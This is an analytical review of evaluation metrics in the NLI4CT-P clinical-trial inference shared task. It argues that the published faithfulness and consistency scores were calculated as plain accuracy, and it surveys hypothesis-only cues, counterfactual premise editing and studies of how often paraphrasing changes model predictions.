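The choice of measure affects which system looks better. In 2023, team I²R's system had an F1 of 0.701 (precision 0.550, recall 0.968). The next system in the table, from team MDC, had an F1 of 0.695 (precision 0.668, recall 0.724). These figures imply that I²R's system labelled about 294 of the 500 statements correctly and MDC's about 341. Real macro F1 would have been about 0.52 for I²R and 0.68 for MDC.

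The 2024 scores appear to come from the same calculation. The clearest evidence is Concordia's published F1 of 0.66. Consistency can be at most 1 − |a − b|, where a and b are the accuracies on the originals and on the new versions. If b was 0.392 and consistency was 0.958, then a was at most about 0.43 across the label-preserving pairs. Even allowing for false originals appearing in more of these pairs than true ones, the system was right on at most 55% of the 500 originals. When the two labels are equally common, macro F1 cannot exceed accuracy, so it cannot have been 0.66. But a system that nearly always answers "entailment" can easily have an F1 of 0.66 for the entailment label.

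On that measure, six of the 25 systems in 2024 scored at or below the 0.667 that a model could get by accepting every statement. Three scored 0.66, and the others scored 0.63, 0.62 and 0.57. Some of the six may still have learned something. A model that is right on 60% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones has an entailment F1 of 0.60, which is lower than the constant predictor's, yet it is right more often. The baseline is hard to beat because correctly rejecting a false statement raises F1 only through precision.

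### Was faithfulness also scored as accuracy?

The error appears to have affected other metrics as well as consistency, although the organisers state in the *Erratum* that those metrics remain valid. I infer this from arithmetic on the published numbers, as shown below, and the organisers have not confirmed it.

By the formula, a faithfulness score should be based on fewer than 864 pairs if the model wrongly rejects any true original, but the published scores look like fractions of 864. Gema and colleagues report 0.9479 for GPT-4, which is 819/864 to four decimal places. The three systems that Liu and Thoma tested scored 0.9039, 0.8970 and 0.8102, or 781, 775 and 700 out of 864. They also split their best score by type of change, into 674 of 750 contradiction rephrasings and 107 of 114 altered numbers, which add up to 781 of 864.

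The two papers together give faithfulness scores for 32 set-ups, and all 32 match a whole number divided by 864. About one in twelve four-decimal scores would match by chance, so coincidence could explain a few matches but not all 32. The set-ups range from a barely functioning 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-4, and it is not believable that every one accepted all 250 true originals.

A result from Gema and colleagues rules out another possible mistake that would produce the same denominator, in which the code counted successes only when the original answer was correct but still divided by 864. They fine-tuned Meditron-7B, a language model for medicine, and it got a faithfulness of 0.9560, or 826/864, with an F1 of 0.198. If that F1 is for the entailment label, Meditron accepted at most 55 of the 250 true originals, and those 55 have at most 279 altered versions between them. Most of the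 826 successes must therefore be on statements whose originals Meditron had rejected, and the formula excludes such statements.

The simplest explanation is that the published faithfulness score is plain accuracy on the 864 altered statements. All of these are false, so the score would be the share that a model labels "contradiction", for whatever reason. The table compares three real models with what the constant predictors would get if all three published scores were calculated as they appear to have been.

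| Model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | 0.667 | 0 | 0.385 |
| Concordia's leaderboard entry | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.392 |
| Always "contradiction" | 0 | 1 | 0.615 |
| BART, 30% of tokens masked | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Meditron-7B, fine-tuned | 0.198 | 0.956 | 0.6165 |

The BART result is from the same Concordia team. In *CLaC at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Marks, Davari and Kosseim (2024) fine-tuned BART, a language model from 2019, while masking a random share of the tokens in both the trial report and the statement. They hoped this noise would stop the model from relying on superficial patterns. Without masking, the model had an F1 of 0.65, a faithfulness of 0.51 and a consistency of 0.54. As they masked more tokens, F1 fell while faithfulness and consistency rose. With 30% of tokens masked, the model ranked first of 28 for faithfulness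 and 28th of 31 for F1. Marks and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between the metrics and suggest looking for a better balance.

Masking seems to have turned BART into something close to a constant predictor, a more mundane explanation that fits the numbers better. A model that answered "contradiction" to a random 95% of items without reading any of them would have an expected F1 of about 0.09, a faithfulness of 0.95 and an uncorrected consistency of 0.60. The masked model had 0.06, 0.95 and 0.60. A real macro F1 of 0.06 would be even stranger, because the model would have to be wrong on at least 93% of the originals, and reversing its answers would give an excellent classifier.

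Meditron is a similar case. Its consistency of 0.6165 corresponds to 2,550 correct answers, five more than it would get by always answering "contradiction". Gema and colleagues are surely right to call its overall performance unsatisfactory, but its faithfulness is the highest in their study, ahead of GPT-4's.

The case that the organisers used the wrong formula rests on the denominators, because these two results don't prove it by themselves. A model that rejects 95% of statements at random would also have an expected faithfulness of 0.95 under the correct formula, since it would reject 95% of the altered versions of the few originals it accepted. The two results do show that, under either formula, a high faithfulness score is meaningful only alongside a respectable F1. The organisers had said they would rank systems by faithfulness and consistency. Under the published scoring, "always contradiction"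 would have averaged 0.81 on those two measures, and only three of the 25 systems did better.

Some of the apparent benefits of prompting methods may also come from changes in how readily a model answers "contradiction". When Gema and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct for a one-word answer, it had an F1 of 0.65, a faithfulness of 0.13 and a consistency of 0.42, close to the scores of a model that always answers "entailment". When they asked it to reason step by step, F1 fell to 0.47, faithfulness rose to 0.59 and consistency rose to 0.51. They conclude that chain of thought makes answers more faithful and consistent, though it may slightly reduce accuracy. But if faithfulness and consistency are measured as accuracy on mostly false statements, any shift towards "contradiction" would raise both. The model's real consistency may well have fallen, because a model that almost always gives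 the same answer is rarely inconsistent.

The mistake probably makes little difference for the strongest systems. GPT-4 accepted 45 of the 864 altered statements. Its F1 of 0.7751 implies that it accepted at least 159 true originals. Those originals have at least 477 altered versions, so its faithfulness by the formula must be at least 0.90. For weaker systems, the gap could be large in either direction, and measuring it would require the original prediction files.

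### Cues in the statement

Correct formulas and a good F1 score would rule out constant predictors, but they would not prove that a model had used the trial report that serves as the premise. NLI4CT-P changes only the statement, so any difference between a model's answers to two versions could come from the statements alone.

Some altered statements look suspicious even without the premise. In one version of the example about the 14-day protocol, the whole treatment lasts three hours, which is unusual for breast cancer. Liu and Thoma quote a more extreme example, in which the original statement is about patients who took 1,000 mg of the drug lapatinib and the altered one changes the dose to 1,000 g. A model could reject a one-kilogram dose without using any information about the trial.

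Suppose a model could recognise every contradiction rephrasing and numerical contradiction by its style, and answered "contradiction" to those and "entailment" to everything else. It would accept all 250 true originals and reject all 864 of their altered versions, for a faithfulness of 1. Its answers on all 3,224 paraphrases, numerical paraphrases and statements with appended text would also match its answers on the originals. It would be inconsistent only on the 912 items in which one falsehood replaces another, so its consistency would be 0.78. Its accuracy on the originals would be 50%. Real stylistic cues are bound to be weaker, but a model that combined them with a modest ability to read the reports could look much more sensitive to the evidence than it is.

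Researchers have known since 2018 that NLI statements can reveal their labels even without the premises. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the statements from ten data sets. On six of the ten, it did better than always giving the most common label. The largest gap was on SNLI, for which crowd workers had read an image caption and written one statement for each label. The network was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the most common label. On another data set it reached 86.6%, higher than the best published result of any model that had the premises. Tsuchiya and, separately, Gururangan and colleagues independently reported similar findings that year on three of the ten data sets.

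A model could score well without the premise partly because some words occur mostly with one label. Poliak and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of times a word appears with a given label by its total number of appearances. They also distinguish between knowledge of the world, which is arguably part of understanding language, and accidental regularities in the data, either of which a model might use when it has no premise. The one-kilogram dose would be an example of world knowledge. The distinction hardly matters when testing whether a model follows a trial report, since a model can use either without the report.

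Two of the ten data sets, like NLI4CT-P, contain statements made by editing sentences. In one, the edit replaced a pronoun with either the noun it refers to or a wrong noun, and the network did no better than chance (49.95%). In the other, the edit replaced a word with either a paraphrase or a word that was not one. Some of the false statements were ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations", and the network did 3.6 points better than always guessing the most common label. Editing therefore does not have to help a model guess the label without the premise, but careless editing can.

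ChatGPT wrote the contradictions in NLI4CT-P, and text from language models has its own cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes classifiers that saw only the statements from three NLI data sets written by language models and from a filtered version of SNLI. Classifiers trained on one model-written data set did much better on the other model-written ones than on SNLI, so different language models seem to leave similar traces when they write a true or a false statement. This is a concern here because several teams in the shared task trained their systems on statements that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for them. However, the evidence is only indirect, because ChatGPT also wrote the paraphrases in NLI4CT-P, so a general machine-written style would not reveal the label, and people corrected the output.

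BERT reached an accuracy of 0.606 in 2023 without seeing the reports, which is direct evidence that the original statements contain a weak cue to their labels. Running the same experiment on the 5,000 perturbed statements would take little compute and would be more relevant to the faithfulness and consistency scores.

Even a strong cue doesn't prove that a model relies on it when the premise is available. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports a more direct test, which replaced every premise with "Something is happening" without retraining the model. The researchers then compared accuracy on SNLI's easy items, whose statements give away the label, with accuracy on the hard ones, whose statements don't. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was 23.3 points more accurate on the easy items and did worse than random guessing on the hard ones. Two other methods turn the premise into images. The gap was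 8.5 points for the one that then answers questions about the images, and 12.2 points for the one that measures how similar the images are to the statement. One could recalculate faithfulness on NLI4CT-P after the same replacement. If the model still changed some answers correctly, it would be doing so without using the trial reports.

Researchers sometimes conclude too much from testing models without the premise. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that two models performed much worse without the premise, and concludes that the statements in its data set contain no cues. The drop shows only that the premise helps. Showing that the statements contain no cues would require the models to do no better than guessing.

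### Changing the premise instead

The obvious remedy is to keep the statement fixed and change the evidence. A model that uses only the statement must give the same answer both times, so its faithfulness is zero however well cues in the statement predict the correct answer.

In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) used reports of 250 randomised cancer trials published in seven major journals between 2005 and 2023. Each trial had two groups of patients and a single primary endpoint, the outcome by which the trial was to be judged. The question was whether the trial had met that endpoint, which 146 had and 104 had not. For each trial they also wrote a counterfactual abstract that reversed the reported outcome and changed as little else as possible. They edited the results and conclusions of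 all 250 abstracts, but only 13 titles and four methods sections.

Their main worry was that a model could recall the outcomes without using the abstracts, because these trials are famous enough that they may have been in its training data. They therefore also tested the models on the title alone and on the DOI alone, the string of characters that identifies a publication. They also paired the edited abstract with the original DOI, so that anything a model had memorized about the trial would conflict with the edited text. The table gives the accuracy of the three models, counting the reversed answer as correct for the edited abstracts.

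| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Edited title and abstract | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Edited title and abstract, original DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The first and fourth rows are enough to calculate a minimum for faithfulness. If a model is right on 97% of the originals and 96% of the edited versions, it must be right on both in at least 93% of pairs, so it changed its answer on at least 96% of the trials it had judged correctly. This is the minimum for Claude, and the other two models have higher ones. (The calculation ignores answers that were not in the required format, at most 2.4%.) Outcomes changed in both directions, so a model that always predicted success or always predicted failure could not score above zero on faithfulness.

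Titles helped the models a good deal, as expected, since some titles state the result. The evidence that the models remembered specific trials is weaker. Always answering "positive" would be right 58.4% of the time, and the confidence intervals for Gemini and Claude on the DOI alone, 0.57 to 0.69, include that figure. Only GPT-5.2 was clearly above it. Windisch and colleagues also note that major journals may favour successful trials, which a model could exploit without remembering any particular one. Restoring the original DOI lowered the scores of Gemini and Claude by about one point each. Their remaining errors were mostly on failed trials that the researchers had rewritten as successes. With the DOI present, Claude missed 10% of those and only 2% of the others.

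GPT-4's results on NLI4CT-P could also reflect memory. Gema and colleagues gave GPT-4 half of each test statement and asked it to write the rest. Its answer matched the original in 3.3% of cases, so it had probably not memorised the statements. It may still have remembered some of the trials, whose reports are public.

The 2026 results are reassuring about current models, but the task was much easier than NLI4CT-P. An abstract usually states in a sentence or two whether the trial met its endpoint, and the researchers rewrote those sentences. GPT-5.2 was slightly more accurate on the edited abstracts than on the real ones, perhaps because the edits made the outcome more explicit. Many NLI4CT statements require a model to combine several lines of a report or compare two reports. Editing the reports would work there too. If someone changed the 14 days in the trial report to ten and kept the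 statement the same, the correct label would become "contradiction", and a model couldn't tell that from the statement alone.

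## What did the 25 systems of the 2024 shared task show?

Teams submitted predictions in January 2024, so the results cover GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and the open models of that winter, all of which newer models have since replaced. Jullien and colleagues report 106 registered participants and more than 1,200 submissions, but they compare only the 25 systems that teams described in papers. They class 17 as generative (the model writes its answer as text) and eight as discriminative (the model outputs a probability for each label).

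Eight systems show the range of approaches. Edinburgh's system, by Gema and colleagues, prompted GPT-4 without examples or further training. NYCU-NLP fine-tuned SOLAR, an open model with 10.7 billion parameters. FZI-WIM, by Liu and Thoma, uses a fine-tuned Mixtral model that writes at least ten chains of reasoning per statement and takes a majority vote. BD-NLP and YNU-HPCC fine-tuned DeBERTa, a discriminative model with under half a billion parameters. IITK prompted Gemini Pro to imagine three clinical experts who reason step by step and drop out when they notice a mistake. iML and T5-Medical used medical versions of T5, an older and much smaller generative model.

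| System | F1 | Faithfulness | Corrected consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (GPT-4) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| NYCU-NLP (SOLAR) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| FZI-WIM (Mixtral) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| BD-NLP (DeBERTa) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| YNU-HPCC (DeBERTa) | 0.77 | 0.67 | Uncertain |
| IITK (Gemini Pro) | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| iML (T5) | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| T5-Medical (T5) | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

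The *Erratum* gives YNU-HPCC a consistency of 0.839, but that figure probably belongs to a different run. The average score listed with it is 0.807, which would require F1 and faithfulness to total 1.58, but the two scores in the task paper total only 1.44.

### Similar F1, different errors

Systems with nearly the same F1 differ widely in faithfulness. GPT-4 and YNU-HPCC's DeBERTa are one point apart on F1 and 28 points apart on faithfulness. For IITK and iML, the faithfulness gap is 62 points. iML is more consistent than GPT-4, even though it rejected only 28% of the altered statements.

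The competition paper *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi, 2024) helps to explain these gaps. It states that the task's F1 is that of the entailment class. It also reports that ClinicalBERT, a model pretrained on health records, answered "contradiction" to everything after the team fine-tuned it. ClinicalBERT scored 1.00 on faithfulness, although the official formula gives no value for such a model. This is strong evidence that the organisers scored faithfulness, like consistency, as plain accuracy.

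A rough calculation shows that systems with similar F1 scores can differ considerably in accuracy. Suppose each system rejected false originals as often as it rejected altered statements. With an F1 of 0.69, IITK would have accepted about 145 of the 250 true originals and 25 of the 250 false ones. iML would have accepted about 231 true ones and 180 false ones. IITK would therefore be right on about 370 of the 500 originals and iML on about 300, despite iML's slightly higher F1. The same calculation puts GPT-4's accuracy at about 0.81 and YNU-HPCC's at about 0.75. So GPT-4 was probably the better system, but part of its lead in faithfulness comes from a greater tendency to answer "contradiction".

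iML's high consistency comes largely from repeated mistakes. Its score rose from 0.518 to 0.846 when the organisers corrected it, and a difference of that size means that iML gave two wrong answers on at least a third of the label-preserving pairs. For FZI-WIM, the correction was only 0.022.

Two teams noticed that faithfulness rises when a model predicts "contradiction" more often. Aguiar and colleagues compared ways of prompting Flan-T5-large, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. With two worked examples, it correctly classified 44% of the true statements in the full test set and 64% of the false ones. With one example of contrastive chain of thought, which pairs a bad explanation with a good one, it correctly classified 20% of the true statements and 82% of the false ones. F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.28, while faithfulness rose from 0.64 to 0.85, an increase they describe as mechanical.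 Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024), in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, also warn that higher faithfulness does not by itself mean better results.

A model can even get a middling faithfulness score without access to the trial reports. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *LMU-BioNLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, fine-tuned four models on the statements alone to see what they could learn from cues in the wording. Their BERT model had a faithfulness of 0.72, higher than ten of the 25 systems in the task paper. Rejecting a random 72% of statements would give the same faithfulness but an expected F1 of only 0.36. BERT's F1 was 0.45, so it had presumably learned something from the wording. Sun and colleagues also found that some simple neural networks with access to the reports made predictions similar to those of the statement-only models. They suspect that these networks made little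 use of the reports.

### Re-examining the organisers' conclusions

The *Erratum* claims that the overall conclusions still stand. This is fair for the main conclusion, that F1 alone is a poor guide to how a system behaves. The organisers' conclusions about consistency are less well supported when the results are recalculated from the corrected scores, as the table shows.

| Comparison | As reported | With corrected scores |
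|---|---|---|
| Consistency, generative minus discriminative | +0.037 | −0.018 |
| Consistency, mid-sized minus small generative models | +0.19 | About −0.03 |
| Consistency, zero-shot minus few-shot prompts | +0.001 | −0.002 |
| Rank correlation of consistency with F1 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Rank correlation of consistency with faithfulness | 0.71 | 0.25 |

After the correction, average consistency is 0.770 for the generative systems and 0.788 for the discriminative ones, which reverses the reported order. The reversal depends on Concordia's discriminative BART entry, which accepted nearly everything. Without that entry, the two types are practically equal both after the correction (0.770 and 0.764) and before it (about 0.68 each), so the reported advantage of generative models on consistency came from one system.

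Their advantage on faithfulness is more robust. Jullien and colleagues put it at 0.15, and it is still 0.07 without Concordia. Two DeBERTa systems, BD-NLP and CaresAI, fit this pattern. Both had corrected consistency scores of 0.83, close to the 0.84 of Edinburgh's GPT-4 and above the 0.78 of the other GPT-4 entry, but their faithfulness was 0.79 and 0.76, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 for the two GPT-4 entries. The organisers suggest that smaller models may be overfitting to peculiarities of the training data. That may be true, but a model that misses part of the evidence could also overlook a change. Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *YNU-HPCC at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, cut off every input at 512 tokens and list lost evidence from long reports among their system's problems.

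It is also not always clear which of the two categories a system belongs in. The organisers count the entry of Aguiar and colleagues as a discriminative ensemble, but the team names prompted Flan-T5-large, a generative model, as its best system, although an ensemble that included Flan-T5's predictions got the same three scores. Moving this one entry to the generative group would widen the discriminative systems' lead in consistency from 0.02 to more than 0.05.

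Among generative systems, Jullien and colleagues found that mid-sized models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, scored higher than smaller ones by 0.10 on F1, 0.40 on faithfulness and 0.19 on consistency. They do not list the systems in each group. A natural division puts the four systems based on T5 in the small group and the eight based on Mistral, Mixtral or SOLAR in the mid-sized group. It leaves out Saama Technologies, which combined Mistral with Gemini Pro. With this division, the mid-sized group leads by 0.11 on the old consistency scores but trails by 0.03 on the corrected ones. It still has a large lead in faithfulness, 0.82 against 0.48.

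Size was evidently not the only thing that affected faithfulness. Three of the four small systems had a faithfulness of 0.5 or less, but the fourth had 0.84. The team TüDuo built that system by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 on additional data made with GPT-3.5.

The organisers also report that models above 70 billion parameters were no better than mid-sized ones on F1 and only slightly better on the other scores. This comparison is weak because the large group consists of GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, whose sizes OpenAI and Google had not published. Most of the mid-sized systems were also fine-tuned for the task, while GPT-4 was not. Gema and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, using the same prompt and no fine-tuning. Meta's Llama 2 scored 0.12 on faithfulness with 7 billion parameters and 0.45 with 13 billion, but its F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.61. This looks more like a shift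 towards answering "contradiction" than an improvement in reading. GPT-4 scored higher than both on every measure.

**Prompting.** A zero-shot prompt describes the task without examples, and a few-shot prompt includes some. Jullien and colleagues report that F1 was 0.025 higher with zero-shot prompts and call the difference significant, but only three systems used few-shot prompts. The differences of 0.001 in faithfulness and consistency are negligible with or without the correction.

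Tests that compared prompts on the same model do not show that zero-shot prompts are generally better. When Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues gave SOLAR two examples, F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.71 and faithfulness fell from 0.90 to 0.83. In tests by Gema and colleagues, two examples raised the F1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct by less than two points and lowered that of the smaller Llama 2 by about one point.

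To show how much prompts matter, the organisers compare two entries that used Gemini Pro, from D-NLP and Saama Technologies. Their scores differ by 0.09 on F1, 0.24 on faithfulness and 0.16 on consistency (0.12 after the correction). But Saama's system also included a Mistral model and some fine-tuning, so the prompt was not the only difference. The two GPT-4 entries are a better example because both used zero-shot prompts without fine-tuning, and their faithfulness scores still differ by 0.09. The organisers acknowledge that they cannot rank prompting strategies across such different models.

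### Does consistency go with the other scores?

The organisers found that consistency rose with F1 and with faithfulness. The scoring error caused part of these correlations, because accuracy on the new versions should rise with accuracy on the originals, and systems that rejected more statements tended to score higher on both consistency and faithfulness. With the corrected scores, consistency's rank correlation falls to 0.57 with F1 and 0.25 with faithfulness. These figures exclude Concordia, as the organisers' own seem to; including it lowers them to 0.45 and 0.11.

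FZI-WIM and the Lisbon team share the highest F1, 0.80, but the correction moves them from 10th and 12th to 15th and 16th of 25 on consistency. UniBuc moves up, as its consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.84. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues had concluded from the lower score and a faithfulness of 0.83 that their system, UniBuc, handled changes of meaning better than rewordings, but the corrected scores no longer show such a difference. After the correction, 12 of the 25 systems score higher on faithfulness than on consistency, down from 17.

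Jullien and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.12 between consistency and F1 among the ten systems with the highest F1. To explain it, they suggest that consistency may reach a ceiling, or that teams may have neglected it while pursuing F1. The corrected correlation is about zero. Neither figure needs an explanation, because ten systems with F1 scores all between 0.75 and 0.80 are not enough to establish a correlation that weak. The organisers' more cautious conclusion, that there is no strict trade-off between consistency and faithfulness, still holds, since NYCU-NLP did very well on both.

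### What the leaderboard cannot separate

Each team chose its model, training data and prompt together, so we cannot tell from the leaderboard which choice mattered. How a team prepared the input matters too. UniBuc shortened the trial reports and kept only the first sentence of each statement that contained the word "trial", which would remove many of the appended definitions. Its consistency therefore depends on the whole procedure, and SOLAR alone might have scored lower.

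The scores also come from selected runs. Jullien and colleagues note that teams tended to submit their highest-scoring results even when these did not come from the system their paper was about. Team RGAT's paper is about a graph attention network, but the team's entry in the results table is GPT-4. Sun and colleagues set out to test large ensembles and scored 31 models and ensembles on the hidden test set. They acknowledge that this has "severe downsides", but they had no other way to measure faithfulness and consistency. Their entry in the task paper matches a single Mistral model trained on GPT-4's reasoning, with a faithfulness of 0.86. If they had chosen the model with the best F1 on the development set, as is usual, they would have reported a faithfulness of 0.77.

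Sorting a leaderboard by F1 can also favor less faithful runs. Zhang and colleagues had one run with an F1 of 0.77 and a faithfulness of 0.67, and another with an F1 of 0.75 and a faithfulness of 0.73. The second had done better on the development set, but the leaderboard listed only the first. Listing the second instead would have reduced the 28-point faithfulness gap to GPT-4 by about a fifth.

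Selection may also explain why the best F1 was lower than the year before, when a team reached 0.856 on the same 500 original statements. The decline is weak evidence that the models had become worse, because the entrants had changed and teams in 2024 had three scores to pursue instead of one. The organisers, however, see it as a sign of how far systems are from clinical use.

Some teams had trained for this kind of test. The organisers name five that made their own altered statements. One of these, Wang and colleagues, generated synthetic examples by changing meanings and swapping in medical vocabulary, and added a task on numerical reasoning. Zhang and colleagues doubled their training data by translating it into another language and back, which produces paraphrases. Jullien and colleagues warn that systems trained in this way may perform less well on kinds of change they have not seen.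 The test set contains only the five kinds that the organisers chose, so it cannot be used to check this.

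## How often does a paraphrase change the prediction?

Studies that only paraphrase the input report rates of changed predictions from 0.3% to 76%. Much of that range comes from what each study counts as a change. The shared task's consistency scores don't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone, because they combine paraphrases with appended definitions and with falsehoods that replace other falsehoods.

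### Fine-tuned NLI models

In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) tested six models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a large three-label data set. The models were BART-large, its smaller copy DistilBART, RoBERTa-large, and DeBERTa in three sizes. The test items came from MultiNLI (in-domain) and from two data sets the models had not trained on, SNLI and ANLI (out of domain). ANLI's creators built it in three rounds from items that existing models got wrong.

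A language model, Flan-T5-XL, rephrased each statement until it had produced five usable paraphrases. A paraphrase was usable if the model under test predicted that it and the original entailed each other. For example, "Sweat built up upon his face" became "The sweat had built up on his face". The researchers then kept only the items whose original the tested model had labelled correctly. If the tested model gives a paraphrase and its original different labels against the same premise, it contradicts its own prediction that the two are equivalent.

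They report two measures. The relaxed fooling rate is the share of items on which at least one of the five paraphrases changes the label. The strict fooling rate counts only changes between entailment and contradiction, except on neutral items, where it counts any change because neutral has no opposite. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Test set | Accuracy on originals | Relaxed fooling rate | Strict fooling rate |
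|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 90% | 12.9% | 6.6% |
| SNLI | 87% | 16.5% | 10.2% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 45% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 32% | 48.5% | 31.3% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33% | 48.2% | 27.0% |

The relaxed rate, which covers only items that the model first got right, averages 12.9% in-domain and 23.7% out of domain. The out-of-domain average weights each data set by its total number of items. Weighting by the number of items the model first got right lowers the average to about 20%, because the models got most of ANLI wrong, which reduces its weight. Their accuracy on ANLI was about a third, which is what guessing among three labels would achieve, so many of their correct answers to the original ANLI items were probably lucky guesses that a paraphrase can easily change.

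Arakelyan and colleagues stress that about half of the changes go to the opposite label, but this is mostly because of how the strict rate treats neutral items. On MultiNLI, a paraphrase changed the label of 13.4% of entailment items but turned only 2.8% into contradictions. It changed the label of 11.2% of contradiction items and turned 3.7% into entailments. Most changes to these items were therefore to neutral, which isn't an option in a two-label test like NLI4CT-P.

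The abstract calls the two averages "performance degradations", but they reflect the worst of five paraphrases, so a user who rephrased a statement once would see a smaller effect. On MultiNLI, the rate for a single paraphrase must lie between 2.6%, if only one of the five paraphrases changed the label on each affected item, and 12.9%, if all five did. If each paraphrase independently had the same chance q of changing the label, the chance of at least one change in five would be 1 − (1 − q)⁵, which equals 12.9% when q is about 2.7%. Real changes cluster on certain items, so the single-paraphrase rate is probably higher than 2.7%.

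DistilBART was the least stable model on MultiNLI and SNLI. It is a distilled model, trained to imitate a larger one, in this case BART. Its accuracy was about three points lower than BART-large's on both data sets, but its relaxed fooling rate was 16.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 12.4% for BART-large, and 23.7% on SNLI, compared with 15.5%. On the third round of ANLI, the two models were a point apart. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that models lose some knowledge of meaning during distillation. The results fit that explanation, but they come from a single pair of models.

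Model size made less difference. On MultiNLI, the relaxed rate fell from 13.8% for the smallest DeBERTa to 11.5% for the largest. On SNLI, it fell from 17.0% for the smallest to 13.4% for the middle size, then rose to 14.7% for the largest. Each model filtered its own paraphrases, so the models were not all tested on the same ones, and small differences between them may not mean much.

### Paraphrases written by people

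The other main source on fine-tuned models is ParaNLU, a collection of 7,782 human-written paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues used it to calculate paraphrastic consistency, the chance that a model is right on both phrasings of the same problem or wrong on both. They took 250 problems from each of four data sets, one about choosing between explanations and three about new facts that strengthen or weaken a conclusion. For each problem, three crowd workers wrote three paraphrases each, while the interface showed them how similar their wording was to the original.

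The researchers chose equal numbers of problems that a filtering algorithm had classed as easy and hard, and spread their selection evenly across levels of RoBERTa's confidence in the right answer. This made the raw accuracies unusually low, so they also reported figures reweighted to match the full test sets. The table shows the reweighted figures for the problems based on SNLI. The last column, which follows from the formula for paraphrastic consistency, is the share of the variance in correctness due to wording.

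| Model | Accuracy on paraphrases | Paraphrastic consistency | Variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short word sequences | 52.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| BiLSTM (an older neural network) | 60.4% | 74.2% | 54% |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 80.5% | 84.1% | 51% |
| GPT-3 Curie, prompted | 51.3% | 88.0% | 24% |

The researchers judged that no model had both high accuracy and high consistency on any of the four data sets. RoBERTa came closest, with a consistency of 86% to 92%, which means it gave different answers to two phrasings of the same problem 8% to 14% of the time. GPT-3 Curie was nearly as consistent as RoBERTa but hardly more accurate than a coin toss.

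These figures can be converted into something closer to a fooling rate. If a model gets one phrasing right, the chance that it gets another wrong is (1 − P_C)/2 divided by its accuracy. For RoBERTa, this chance is between 5% and 8%, depending on the data set. Its relaxed fooling rate of 11.6% on MultiNLI implies a single-paraphrase rate between 2.3% and 11.6%, so the two studies are compatible, although their tasks differ.

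People seem to write harder paraphrases than machines do. Srikanth and colleagues also collected 7,295 paraphrases from GPT-3 and another generator, and RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human ones for three of the four data sets. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure. Srikanth and colleagues criticise Arakelyan and colleagues, arguing that automatic paraphrases alone are not enough and that requiring entailment in both directions excludes the harder ones. If so, the fooling rates probably underestimate how often ordinary rewording changes the prediction.

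Reliance on telltale words, which a paraphrase removes, cannot be the main cause of the inconsistency. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a second RoBERTa on the new fact alone, without the situation or conclusion it bears on. The problems this model could solve were likely to contain such words, and the rest were unlikely to. On the SNLI-based problems, the full model was more consistent where the words were likely (91.4%) than where they were unlikely (84.0%). The difference was about a point on one of the other data sets and went the other way on the third.

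### Larger language models in 2026

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They measured the mismatch rate, which is how often a model's answer to the original wording differs from its most common answer across the paraphrases. For GPT-4.1, it ranged from 3% on school-level arithmetic problems (GSM8K) to 14% on obscure facts (SimpleQA). They also counted the questions on which a model's answers fell under more than one label, such as correct and incorrect, across all the phrasings. This happened on 8% to 30% of questions for GPT-4.1 and on up to 48% for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. Average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the originals.

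In October the group published a larger study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 20 models on six benchmarks. The newest model was GPT-5.4-mini. The group calls a question brittle for a model if the model answers some phrasings correctly and others incorrectly. For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and over 20% on GSM8K. Only 6% were brittle on SimpleQA, because most models got most of those questions wrong in every phrasing.

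Some of these changes could be random, since a model can give two different answers to the same prompt. The October study checked this with four models and three benchmarks, sampling five answers to each of seven phrasings. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, answers to different phrasings disagreed more often than repeated answers to one phrasing. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen3-8B's answers differed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed. So rewording does have an effect, but in this example random variation alone would produce more than a third of the 17.2%.

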